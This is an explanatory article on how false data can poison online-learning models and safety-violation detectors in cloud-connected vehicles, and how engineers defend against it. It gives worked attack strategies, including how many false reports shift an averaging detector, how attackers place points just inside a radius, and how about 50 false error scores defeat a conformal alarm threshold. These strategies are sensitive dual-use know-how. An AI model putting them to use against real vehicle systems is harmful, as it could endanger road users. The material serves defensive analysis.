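# Defending cloud-connected vehicles that learn online against malicious data

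## How vehicles learn from shared data and where false data can enter

A cloud-connected vehicle sends data to remote servers and receives data, maps or model updates from them. It often sends a compact description of a drive rather than raw video. The description records where the vehicle was, how fast it went, and which signs and lane markings it passed. Servers combine the descriptions from many vehicles, so each vehicle can use information about roads and situations that its own sensors never recorded. For example, a car can slow for roadworks around the next bend because other cars drove through them that morning.

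Pooling data also lets an attacker influence how a car behaves without tampering with the car itself. False reports in the pool can alter a model that learns from it, and in the worst case the altered model stops flagging vehicles that are becoming unsafe. Engineers have several defences against this and usually combine them, but they disagree about which one they can rely on to keep the vehicle safe.

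### From one car's sensors to another car's decisions

Suppose a car leaves a motorway by a curved exit. Its satellite receiver, cameras and motion sensors each estimate its position, and on-board software combines the estimates into a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over time. The software shrinks this record before sending it to the cloud. *REM Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes packets of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, small enough for a 3G connection. Mobileye's cloud software compares each packet with the existing map and updates the map where it finds a change. The cars then receive the revised map, so the next one to take the exit has it before the bend is visible.

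Besides kerbs and crossings, the map contains typical driving paths and average comfort speeds (Mobileye, 2026), both of which summarise how other people drove. If reports of 90 km/h start to arrive from an exit that drivers take at 60 km/h, the average rises unless some check rejects them. How far it rises depends on how many cars must agree before the software changes the map, and Mobileye does not give that number.

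Other designs feed the trajectory to a prediction model, which forecasts where nearby vehicles will be in the next few seconds. To train such a model, software splits a recorded trajectory in two, gives the model the earlier part, and adjusts the model's parameters according to how far the forecast is from the later part. This requires no human labeling, so the training can run unattended. It also helps an attacker, because if someone submits a falsified trajectory, meaning a reported sequence of positions and speeds that no vehicle drove, the model is trained to match its false later part.

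A variant called federated learning keeps the trajectory in the car. Each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model update to a server, which combines the updates and returns the result. This protects privacy, but a car can still train on false data or send a false update.

The work is divided among the cloud, roadside units and the vehicles themselves, mostly by how quickly a result is needed. *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, a 2023 conference paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues, assigns the cloud heavy tasks that can wait, such as training large models for perception, prediction and planning, and giving travel advice across a whole city. Roadside units (fixed radio stations with computers and often sensors) handle lighter tasks that need a quick exchange, such as sharing a view of a junction and coordinating the vehicles in it. Each vehicle remains responsible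 for avoiding collisions, even when it can't reach the cloud or the roadside units. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, divides the work in much the same way for robots, factories and vehicles. It concludes that long-horizon learning suits the cloud, while fast safety-critical control loops usually need to run locally or at the roadside.

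The separation is not complete, though. Liu and colleagues note that on a congested radio channel, several seconds can pass between safety messages, and a controller may have to fill the gap with predictions. A model that learned in the cloud then affects the car's braking decisions. European law also lets a car depend on outside sensors for driving in one narrow case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, use the car park's sensors, provided that the outside information stays available and secure while the system runs.

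### Which components learn, and how often

Online learning means updating a model continually as new data arrives, instead of training it once. In the doctoral thesis *Applying Collaborative Online Active Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Liu (2022) argues for using it in vehicles. A car that updates its model from only the newest data points needs little memory, and each update takes little computation. The model also adapts when the car passes from suburb to city or from sun to rain, because old data gradually counts for less. Many online learners use a window of a fixed number of recent data points and discard older ones.

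Maps are the clearest case of continual updating in cars that people already drive. Mobileye's *Road Experience Management* describes map generation as fully automated, with updates in near-real time. Over 8 million vehicles supplied data covering 34 billion miles in 2025, and the carmaker Stellantis plans to use the system in some models from 2027. Since the map includes typical paths and speeds, it also contains a simple model of normal driving. However, the system continually updates a shared map, which is far from a car rewriting its own driving policy. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport body, treats validating the data both on and off the vehicle as a requirement for any map that vehicles update for one another.

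Driving models, by contrast, change through reviewed releases. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes software that flags poor driving in fleet data, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the retrained model in simulation. Waymo deploys a new version only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework, and a separate on-board layer checks the model's trajectories. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) gives a steering committee and a safety board roles in deciding whether a release is ready.

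Releases can still be quick. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026 and had the new software on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so an outsider can't enrol one and send data, but can still act in front of the cars' sensors. Reviewers can catch a poisoned model only if their tests include the situation in which it fails.

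Trajectory predictors that learn from messages between different owners' vehicles are still at the research stage. Wang and Yan (2023), in *Federated Learning-based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction against Cyberattacks*, used federated learning to train one on VeReMi, a public dataset of vehicle messages that includes known false ones. The five kinds of false message gave a constant value, a constant offset from the truth, a random value, a random offset, or the appearance of a vehicle coming to a stop. In the scenarios with the most attackers, their method improved trajectory prediction by up to 54.86% and attack detection by up to 6.99% over the methods they compared it with. These falsehoods are crude, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts.

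Detectors meant to catch false messages can also learn from shared data. An early example, *Efficacy of Statistical and Artificial Intelligence-based False Information Cyberattack Detection Models* (2021), places the detector in a roadside unit and tries statistical methods that detect when the pattern of a message stream shifts. More recent work studies attacks on the detector itself. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), each participant trains a small neural network to classify messages as benign or malicious using up to 22 features, including position, speed and agreement with neighbouring reports. Some malicious messages overlap with benign ones on these features, which allows an attack in which every poisoned training sample is correctly labelled.

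The stakes are highest for the safety-violation detector, which raises an alarm when a vehicle breaks, or is about to break, a safety condition such as a minimum gap. The detector can measure the present gap, but it needs a prediction to tell whether the vehicle is about to break the condition, and that prediction can come from a learned model. Say two cars are 30 metres apart and the rear one is closing at 5 metres per second. If nobody brakes, they will be 10 metres apart in four seconds, and a detector with a 12-metre minimum should raise an alarm. If the model has learned from shared trajectories that drivers brake early at this spot, it will predict a wider gap and the detector may not raise an alarm, which is correct only if the trajectories were real. Detectors that keep learning from other vehicles' data in this way exist only in research.

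Approval rules help to explain why maps update continually and driving software does not. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of UN vehicle-regulation papers, includes a record of a UN working party's session at which the carmakers' association OICA discussed online learning. OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval if the vehicle's own approval depends on that software. Such a rule is hard to apply to a model that changes every minute, and harder still if vehicles learn individually, since each car would end up with different software. An earlier session record at GlobalAutoRegs lists learning in individual vehicles as an issue that regulators had yet to address.

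UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, with a shared method of validation. In October the Netherlands proposed regulating vehicle AI through the manufacturer's management processes, including its control of data and of changes. According to the summary at GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this would avoid re-approval of model updates. If the UN adopts the proposal, catching a poisoned update will depend more on the manufacturer's own controls.

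### One bad decision or a changed model

Data injection means adding false data to what a system receives. Sometimes the attacker wants an immediate effect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a spoofed message reporting that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a bus, where the receiving car's sensors cannot see. The car brakes hard although no pedestrian is there, which may cause a crash. The message does not change the car's models, so it does not affect later decisions.

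Poisoning is data injection meant to change what a model learns, and therefore its later decisions. The false trajectories may describe calm driving, and the harm may come days later in a different car, after the attacker has stopped sending data. An investigator who checks only the messages that car received just before a crash will find nothing wrong.

Papers define data poisoning differently. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Ban, uses the term for attacks on both training and live decisions, and acknowledges that this stretches it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) separates attacks on the data, on the model, and on the input when the model is used. Limiting the term to attacks on training suits vehicles that learn, because a defence that prevents one bad decision may do nothing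 for a model that has already shifted. A car that checks a reported pedestrian against its own camera is safe from that false message, but the message may still be stored in the cloud as training data.

When a model learns online, a single false report can influence a decision now and enter the window of data used for the model's next update. An attacker can also add false data for as long as the model keeps learning, rather than only before a one-time training run ends.

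### Where false data gets in

The routes into the shared pool differ in cost and in the skill they take.

- Spoofed sensors: an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, or replays old laser returns to a lidar (a laser range sensor), and a car with nothing wrong in its software then reports a false position or a false object. Roadside sensors are easier targets because they don't move, and Liu and colleagues point out that one successful attack on them can affect many vehicles at the same time.
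- A compromised vehicle or roadside unit: someone who controls the software of a genuine device can send false reports with a valid certificate, the digital credential that lets a receiver check that a message came from an authorised device.
- False radio messages: vehicles broadcast their position and speed to others nearby, and an attacker within range can exploit flaws in the protocol, or in a manufacturer's version of it, to forge or alter these broadcasts.
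- Fake accounts: in a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent senders. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes ghost vehicles that make a free road look jammed, so that routing software sends real drivers elsewhere.
- A breached cloud service: stolen credentials or a badly protected interface may let an attacker submit reports in the name of many vehicles at once.

Spoofing can cause a car to send false data even though its owner has done nothing wrong and its certificate is valid.

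### What the attacker can do, know and want

All the defences in dispute must handle an outside attacker who can add data but cannot edit the stored data or the model. The attacker may use any of the routes above. In federated learning, a false model update counts as added data. A cloud breach is covered only to the extent that it lets the attacker submit reports. An attacker who can rewrite the database or the model does not need to submit false data, and the remedy is ordinary server security.

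How much an attacker knows matters as much as the route the attack takes. Wang and colleagues describe the usual scale, which runs from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the target system completely, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and its training data. A black-box attacker must either develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one, or send inputs to the real system and learn from its responses. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Full white-box knowledge is often unrealistic, but defenders test against it because it is the worst case.

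For vehicles, the grey-box attacker is probably the one to plan for. Anyone can buy a car, study its software and read the published research on detectors, but the cloud's training data and thresholds stay hidden. Such an attacker can prepare stealthy data, which is false data chosen to pass the checks the defender is known to use. A defence is therefore weak if it works only while its rules stay secret, or if it has been tested only on random positions and constant offsets.

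An attacker can try to make a safety-violation detector miss an unsafe situation (a missed violation) or raise an alarm in a safe one (a false alarm). Attacks on vehicle cameras and lidars have similar aims. Liu and colleagues cite many attacks that hide a real car or pedestrian so that the victim vehicle crashes, and others that create a phantom one so that it brakes for no reason.

False alarms are easier to notice than missed violations. When a car brakes or warns for no reason, the driver sees an empty road and the manufacturer hears about it. A missed violation goes unnoticed unless somebody crashes or reviews the recordings. But false alarms can also lead to missed violations. Engineers who receive many complaints about needless braking may raise the threshold for an alarm, which causes the system to miss real violations too. Counting only the crashes that follow directly from an attack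 would therefore understate the damage.

There are four views on what the main defence against this attacker should be. The first is to check the sender's identity, so that the system accepts data only from devices with valid certificates and can expel those that misbehave. The second is to check the content of each report, whoever sent it, for consistency with physics, the road and other reports. The third is to use a learning method that combines contributions so that a minority of false ones has limited effect. The fourth is to assume that some false data will get through and rely for safety on a local safety layer, which is on-board control that can prevent a collision using only the vehicle's own sensors and fixed rules.

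## How false data shifts a model that keeps learning

Suppose a detector monitors one stretch of motorway and stores only the average time gap between following cars, currently 2.0 seconds. It flags any gap that differs from the average by more than 0.5 seconds and updates the average with every other gap. An attacker who wants the detector to accept tailgating cannot edit the stored average directly, but can report false gaps.

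One can prove how far false data can push a model this simple. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does so for detectors that guard web servers. Their learner keeps the average of past data points and flags a new point if it lies farther than a radius r from that average. A point can contain many measurements, such as speed, position and gap. In the motorway example it contains one, and r is 0.5 seconds.

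### Why false points sit just inside the radius

A false report of a 0.3-second gap doesn't change the average, because the detector flags it and leaves it out. The detector accepts a report of 1.9 seconds, but that report barely lowers the average. An attacker can lower it most by reporting 1.5 seconds, the shortest gap the detector accepts. If the average rests on 1,000 gaps, that report lowers it by a thousandth of 0.5 seconds, from 2 to 1.9995. The shortest accepted gap falls by the same amount, so the next false report can be 1.4995 seconds. No report looks unusual when it arrives, but enough of them will lower the average to a gap that the detector would have flagged at the start.

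Kloft and Laskov prove that this strategy is the best one against an averaging learner if the attacker can add data but not change or delete what is stored. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current average, but they argue that someone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the average anyway. That argument applies fairly well to roads, since anyone can stand on a bridge and time the gaps between cars.

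The shift D measures the attacker's progress as how far the average has moved towards the attacker's goal, divided by the radius r. Each well-placed false point lies one radius ahead of the current average, so it increases D by the weight the learner gives to a single point. The three results differ mainly in how that weight changes.

### How far the average can move

If the learner keeps all its data, every new point counts for a little less than the one before. Starting from n honest points, the false points have weights 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, and after i of them

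D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Because the logarithm grows slowly, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the shift. Reaching D takes at least n(e^D − 1) points, even if the attacker supplies every point after the first n. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,086 false reports. In the motorway example, that would bring the average down to a gap of half a second, or about 15 metres at 110 km/h. The protection comes from the honest data already stored, so on a newly opened road with only ten reports, 201 false ones would be enough for the same shift.

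With a fixed window of n points, the weight stays at 1/n, so D = i/n and the same shift takes only 3,000 false reports. Strictly, this result applies to a learner that makes room for each new point by removing one copy of the average itself, so it doesn't need to store the points. If the learner removes a random point instead, the result holds on average. Most windows drop the oldest point, which is rather worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The first points removed are honest ones near the old average, and each removal helps the attacker, so the same calculation for this rule gives roughly 1,700 false reports. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve variety. In simulation, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of false points, and it grew faster when each point contained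 more measurements.

In both results, the attacker supplies all the new data, which is unrealistic on a busy road. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider an attacker who supplies only some of it, so that each new point is false with probability v, independently of the others. Honest points come from a fixed distribution centred on the starting average, they all lie within the original radius, and the learner always accepts them. The window has a fixed size and follows the average-removal rule.

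A false point now pushes the average forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per arrival is therefore

[v − (1 − v)D] / n,

which falls to zero when D reaches v/(1 − v). The expected shift climbs towards that value and never passes it. An attacker with a 5% share can never shift the average by more than about 0.053 radii in expectation, or 0.026 seconds on the motorway. A 20% share gives 0.25 radii, or an eighth of a second. To get to three radii the attacker would have to supply 75% of the data.

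Such an attacker eventually gains almost nothing by continuing. With a 5% share and a window of 1,000, the expected shift reaches 61% of its limit after 1,000 arrivals, and years of further false reports would add only the remaining 39%. Chance runs of false points can still push the average past the limit temporarily, but these overshoots shrink as the window grows. When Kloft and Laskov simulated a 5% share with a window of 100,000 points, the average followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 arrivals.

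However, an attacker's influence on an average depends on their share of the data behind that average. Someone who sends a tiny fraction of a country's reports might send nearly all the reports from a quiet road at night, so the number of sources one attacker can control matters a great deal.

### A limit on false alarms, and a test on web traffic

One of the assumptions gets weaker as the attack proceeds. If the average gap falls to 1.8 seconds, the detector starts to flag honest gaps of 2.4 seconds and leaves them out, and they no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. The system monitors its false-alarm rate, and if the rate exceeds a limit α, it restores a safe earlier average and stops learning for a time. If honest data is also spread symmetrically around the starting average, the expected shift cannot exceed

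(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5%, the limit for a 5% share rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and for a 20% share from 0.25 to 0.256. The learner can therefore reject some honest points and keep nearly all of the protection, provided someone can tell how many of its alarms are false. The proposed method is to hold new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate that rate. Such a delay may be acceptable for a web server, but it is too long for a map that has to warn of roadworks on the morning they start.

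Their test used 2,950 real web requests and 69 malicious ones from 20 kinds of known exploit. For each kind, they calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need before the detector accepted the exploit as normal. These shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated an attack with one of the exploits with a calculated share of 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the calculation predicted the threshold well, at least for this exploit.

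The same test also shows that a small shift can be enough. The 20 exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, far less than three radii. An attacker supplying 5% of the new data would have failed with all of them, though only narrowly with the closest, while one supplying 20% would have succeeded every time. When the attacker controlled all the new data and the learner had 250 training points, the false requests needed for any exploit never exceeded 35% of that number. A mathematical limit on the shift is therefore useful only if one also knows how close dangerous cases lie to the edge of normal ones. Nobody in this work has measured that distance for driving, where a gap of 1.45 seconds differs very little from one of 1.5.

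### The window dilemma

Unlimited memory makes the attacker's work grow exponentially, but it slows the learner in the same way when the road really changes. If a detector has averaged gaps at an exit for three years and roadworks then alter how everyone drives there, new reports will take years to outweigh the old ones. Kloft and Laskov point out that keeping all the data defeats the purpose of online learning, and they suggest a large window as a compromise.

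The trouble is that the learner gives honest and false reports the same weight. For the average-removal rule, the cost of each window size is easy to work out:

| Window | Honest reports needed to absorb half of a real change | False reports needed for a shift of three radii |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 30,000 |

The middle column assumes that the change is small enough for the learner to accept the new honest reports. A window ten times shorter adapts to changes in the road ten times faster, but takes a tenth as much false data to poison. No choice of window improves one column of the table without worsening the other.

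The situation is a little better if the attacker really is confined to a small share, because the limit v/(1 − v) does not depend on n. With a short window, the average then reaches the same expected limit sooner and fluctuates more around it. But a short window also makes it harder to guarantee that the attacker's share stays small. To fill a window of 10,000, the attacker must outnumber honest drivers for a long time, while a burst of 100 false reports in a quiet hour can fill a window of 100 and move the average by a full radius.

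### Models that learn by small corrections

Few useful models are plain averages. Most have parameters, or weights, that the training software corrects a little after each example. In online gradient descent, the standard version of this for streaming data, the weights w change at each time t by the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) + ∇Ω(wₜ)).

Here xₜ is the input and yₜ is the correct answer, or label. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on this example. Its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the rule moves the weights in the opposite direction. Ω is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and the learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. The averaging update described above is the special case where the loss is half the squared distance between the average and the new point, there is no penalty, and the learning rate is 1/n. With the same loss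 and no penalty, a constant rate behaves like a fixed window, and a rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t behaves like unlimited memory.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) treats the attack on such a learner as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a clean stream of T examples and may change at most K of them. A basic filter forces every example into a fixed range, so values outside it don't help the attacker. Given these limits and the update rule above, the attacker picks the changes that maximise a measure of harm f, such as the error rate. If only the finished model matters, the attacker maximises f(w_T), the harm done by the final weights. If the model is in use while it learns, the attacker maximises the sum of f(wₜ) over the whole stream. The second objective applies to a safety-violation detector that learns on the road, because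 every intermediate version is used to monitor real cars.

Poisoning a model that keeps learning is harder than poisoning a fixed dataset, because changing one example alters every later set of weights, and the same false example does different damage at different positions. Wang and Chaudhuri tested their attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, spam emails and artificial points. On clean data, every learner was more than 90% accurate. Attacks that accounted for the order of the examples did more damage than attacks that ignored it or only reversed labels. Final models were easier to damage than the full series of intermediate models, which is mildly encouraging for detectors in continuous use.

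Wang and Chaudhuri also found that learners whose rate decays fast were the most vulnerable, whereas shrinking weights protect Kloft and Laskov's learner. The results differ because the attacks begin at different times. Kloft and Laskov's learner has n honest points in its average before any false one arrives, so the attacker never gets a large step. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the attacker could change examples from the start of the stream, when the steps were largest, and the rate then fell so quickly that later honest examples could not undo the harm. Slow learning therefore protects a model that has already learned from good data, but it also preserves early damage. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over the recent half of the stream, though they did not test that defence.

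### How much of the stream the attacker has to see

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire data stream and its order in advance. A real attacker can't know future traffic, so their results might seem to exaggerate the danger. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) tested how much this foresight helps by comparing a "clairvoyant" attacker, who has it, with one who sees only past data and the current model. The second attacker uses past data to predict future data, plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives.

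In an artificial test with 500 examples, Zhang and colleagues scored each attack by combining the size of its changes with the model's remaining distance from the attacker's target, so a lower score was better for the attacker. Making no changes scored 3,643, the clairvoyant attacker scored 1,256, and the attacker who saw only the past scored 1,265. On ten real datasets, the planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on the seven where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time cut its planning to 20 steps, and it did worse. So an attacker's inability to see future data does very little to protect a learner if the stream is statistically steady. All the examples came from fixed distributions. Traffic is less regular, but it does have daily patterns that an attacker could learn.

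An attacker may not even need to plan ahead. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker who changes only the labels and considers only the effect on the next update. Zhang and colleagues had found such greedy attacks barely better than no attack, but their version minimised only the immediate objective. Margiotta and colleagues gave extra weight to the model's next state and tuned that weight on past data. Their greedy attack then came close to the clairvoyant attack.

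They also found that accuracy is a poor warning signal. In their theory for a simple linear model with large batches (groups of examples that the learner processes in one step), the weights move steadily towards the attacker's target as the attack gets stronger. Accuracy doesn't change until the weights are halfway to the target, and then it drops sharply. Experiments on images of digits, cats and dogs showed the same sharp drop past a critical attack strength. An engineer who monitors only the error rate could therefore miss that a model is close to failing.

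Small batches helped the attacker. At one fixed attack strength, the paper's formula for the linear model puts the average weights 75% of the way to the target when examples arrive one at a time, and 55% of the way with batches of ten. For large batches, the figure drops from 50% to about 17% if the attacker can alter only a fifth of each batch and does not compensate for the rest, because the unaltered examples hold the model back, as they do with the averaging learner.

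All three of these attackers can alter genuine examples on their way to the learner. An outsider who can only add reports to a fleet's pool has to outweigh the honest examples instead. But an outsider who submits a falsified trajectory chooses both the input and the label, because a predictor takes its label from the later part of the same trajectory. The combined effect of these differences is hard to judge. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classes an attack as frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to time, and separately considers whether the attacker's budget for each attack also grows. A constant share of false reports counts as frequent, while a single burst does not.

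### Models that adapt without labels

Some models keep changing after deployment without any labels. In test-time adaptation, a model trained on clear images might adjust to foggy ones as they arrive. A common method, Tent, changes the parameters to make the model's predictions more confident and recalculates certain internal averages from the current batch. If several users share the model, one user's images can therefore alter the answers another receives. An attacker doesn't need to supply a wrong label, since the adaptation relies on the model's own predictions.

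Early attacks on this process gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) notes that one needed full knowledge of the changing model, and another used a substitute model to prepare its false data before adaptation began. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which the attacker acts during adaptation and cannot see the model's current parameters or other users' data. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 work under similar limits.

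*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to federated learning. Each participant adapts an image classifier to its own unlabelled data before sharing its update, and the attacker sees only the combined model that comes back. The attacker uses that model's history to estimate what the others are contributing, then makes false images whose internal statistics resemble those of ordinary ones. In the main experiment, five of ten participants were malicious, and half of the images in their batches were false. With Tent and plain averaging of updates, the honest participants' accuracy fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on a test with ten classes of object, and from 68.13% to 55.15% on one with a hundred.

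On the harder test, honest participants who used Tent but did not share updates scored 67.18%, so most of the damage came through the shared model. Cutting the batch size from 200 images to 10 lowered overall accuracy on that test from 63.47% to 47.01%. This fits Margiotta and colleagues' result, although smaller batches also meant more rounds of sharing, which gave attackers more chances to do harm. Half of all participants is a very large share for an outside attacker to control, and even then accuracy fell only modestly on the easier test.

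A more selective attack barely changes overall accuracy. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) aimed to make the model misclassify only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch. Their attacker knows the original public model but not the adaptation method, and can't see other users' images. The attacker simulates adaptation on a private set of images and adjusts small distortions in them until the model misclassifies marked images while its predictions for the rest stay nearly the same. The distorted images must then be in the same batch as the victim's images.

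Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of marked images in the ten-class test, 67% to 93% with a hundred classes, and 88% to 97% in a larger test based on the ImageNet photo collection. Without the attack, the model assigned fewer than 4% of marked images to the attacker's chosen class. One existing defence discards images the model is uncertain about, but it failed because the false images made the model more confident than normal ones did. Another replaces averages with medians in the model's internal statistics, which left the success rate at around 80%. Averaging the model's weights over time cut it to about 13%, but simple changes to the false images, such as blurring and cropping, raised it again to about 41%.

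The attacker's data must share a batch or a combined model with the victim's, so a vehicle's exposure depends on whether it adapts alone. A car that adapts only to its own camera never mixes its images with a stranger's, so the attacker would have to put something in front of the lens. When a cloud service adapts one model to images from many cars, the attacker's images can be mixed with everyone else's.

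Both attacks used standard collections of small everyday images or web photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar faults, not driving data. Researchers have also poisoned driving models, but in *ConSeg* (2025) and *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) the attacker poisons the data before training, and the model does not adapt afterwards. Both papers target models that label every pixel of an image. *ConSeg* used street scenes from the Cityscapes and BDD100K collections and by default poisoned 10% of the training set. *Poisoning the Pixels* used a trigger that an attacker could print as a sticker. A survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, lists federated and continual learning among the areas that still need exploring.

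## How a shifted model misses safety violations

Whether a shifted model makes driving less safe depends on how the safety-violation detector uses it. Some detectors use only the model's forecast of where other cars will be in a few seconds. Others use the model as their standard of normal driving, or use its recent errors to set the alarm threshold. False data shifts the forecast, the standard or the threshold, depending on the design, and can cause missed violations or false alarms.

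### A fixed rule fed by a learned forecast

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rule for warning drivers. An engineer picks a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car, and a minimum for it. The system uses a learned model's forecast to calculate the future score and warns the driver if it is below the minimum. With perfect forecasts, the rule would catch every violation.

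False data can't change the minimum gap, because an engineer wrote it into the software, but it can change the forecast. In the earlier example, a rear car closes at 5 metres per second, and the detector looks four seconds ahead for a gap below 12 metres. If the model forecasts constant speeds, the alarm comes when the cars are 32 metres apart. Suppose false trajectories teach the model that drivers at this spot brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared. The forecast gap is then 8 metres wider, so the alarm comes at 24 metres, 1.6 seconds late.

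The detector can limit the delay by also measuring the current gap with the vehicle's own sensors. It then raises the alarm when the measured gap is under 12 metres, whatever the model forecasts. In this example, a bad forecast can delay the alarm by up to four seconds, which would leave 2.4 seconds before the cars touch instead of 6.4.

A shifted forecast can also cause false alarms. For example, a model that has learned from false reports of sudden stops may wrongly forecast that the car ahead will brake hard. An engineer can avoid both kinds of shift by assuming that every car keeps its present speed and heading. The planner in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) calculates time to collision this way. The calculation uses no learned forecast that shared data could shift, but it doesn't account for a car that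 is about to turn or brake.

### A learned standard of normal driving

A detector can also flag whatever is unusual according to the model, instead of applying a rule about gaps. One detector that Farid and colleagues tested raises an alarm when a car makes a movement to which the model had assigned too low a probability. Even without malicious data, such a detector reacts to harmless surprises, such as a car that turns away when the model had predicted it would go straight.

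Farid and colleagues therefore designed a detector that reacts only when things turn out worse than forecast. It samples possible futures from the model, gives less safe outcomes higher scores, and raises an alarm if the real outcome scores higher than nearly all of the samples. In tests on two public driving datasets, it was better than the other detectors compared at telling harmful forecasting failures from the rest.

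False data can change what both detectors treat as normal. If enough false trajectories show cars cutting in closely, the model rates close cut-ins as probable, and neither detector raises an alarm when a real car does this. Farid and colleagues prove limits on their detector's error rates relative to the outcomes the model forecasts. These limits still hold for a poisoned model, but an alarm then means only that the outcome was bad compared with what that model forecast.

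The averaging detector described earlier began to flag legitimate long gaps as its average fell, and these false alarms gave some warning of an attack. A model that stores several patterns of normal driving might give no such warning. It may learn to accept tailgating while still accepting long gaps, so engineers who monitor the false-alarm rate would see no change.

Some monitors are meant to keep learning after deployment. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes one that learns in which conditions a car's camera software is unreliable. It groups driving conditions by features such as weather, type of road and image contrast, and stores a rule for each group about whether the software tends to make mistakes in those conditions. Each new example first tests the monitor and then updates it, either by adjusting an existing group or by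 starting a new one. False examples of the software working well in heavy rain could presumably stop the monitor from warning about rain. Salvi and colleagues did not test any attack. Their design notifies a person to review the monitor once it is accurate enough, and that review might catch a crude attack.

### A threshold set from recent errors

An engineer who doesn't know how large a normal forecasting error is can let past errors set the threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to do this with a guaranteed error rate. The system stores the model's n most recent errors, for example how many metres each car ended up from its forecast position. If these error scores come from safe driving, an alarm in a similar case is a false alarm, and the engineer chooses the share α of such cases that may raise one. The system sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses as its threshold the score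 at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee requires the stored cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next safe case then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α.

With 1,000 scores and a 5% target, k is 950.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. Suppose an attacker replaces some of the scores with very large ones by reporting cars that ended up far from where the model forecast. If they replace 49, the threshold is the largest of the 951 genuine scores that remain. Replacing one more leaves only 950 genuine scores, so the 951st smallest is a false one that the attacker can make as large as they like.

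The detector weakens well before that point:

| False scores among the 1,000 | Threshold | Safe driving that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951st smallest of 1,000 honest scores | 5.0% |
| 20 | 951st smallest of 980 honest scores | 3.1% |
| 40 | 951st smallest of 960 honest scores | 1.0% |
| 49 | Largest of 951 honest scores | 0.1% |
| 50 | Smallest false score | Attacker's choice |

With 49 false scores, the detector misses every violation whose error score is no larger than the largest honest score. It also raises about one-fiftieth as many false alarms as usual, so an engineer might think it has improved.

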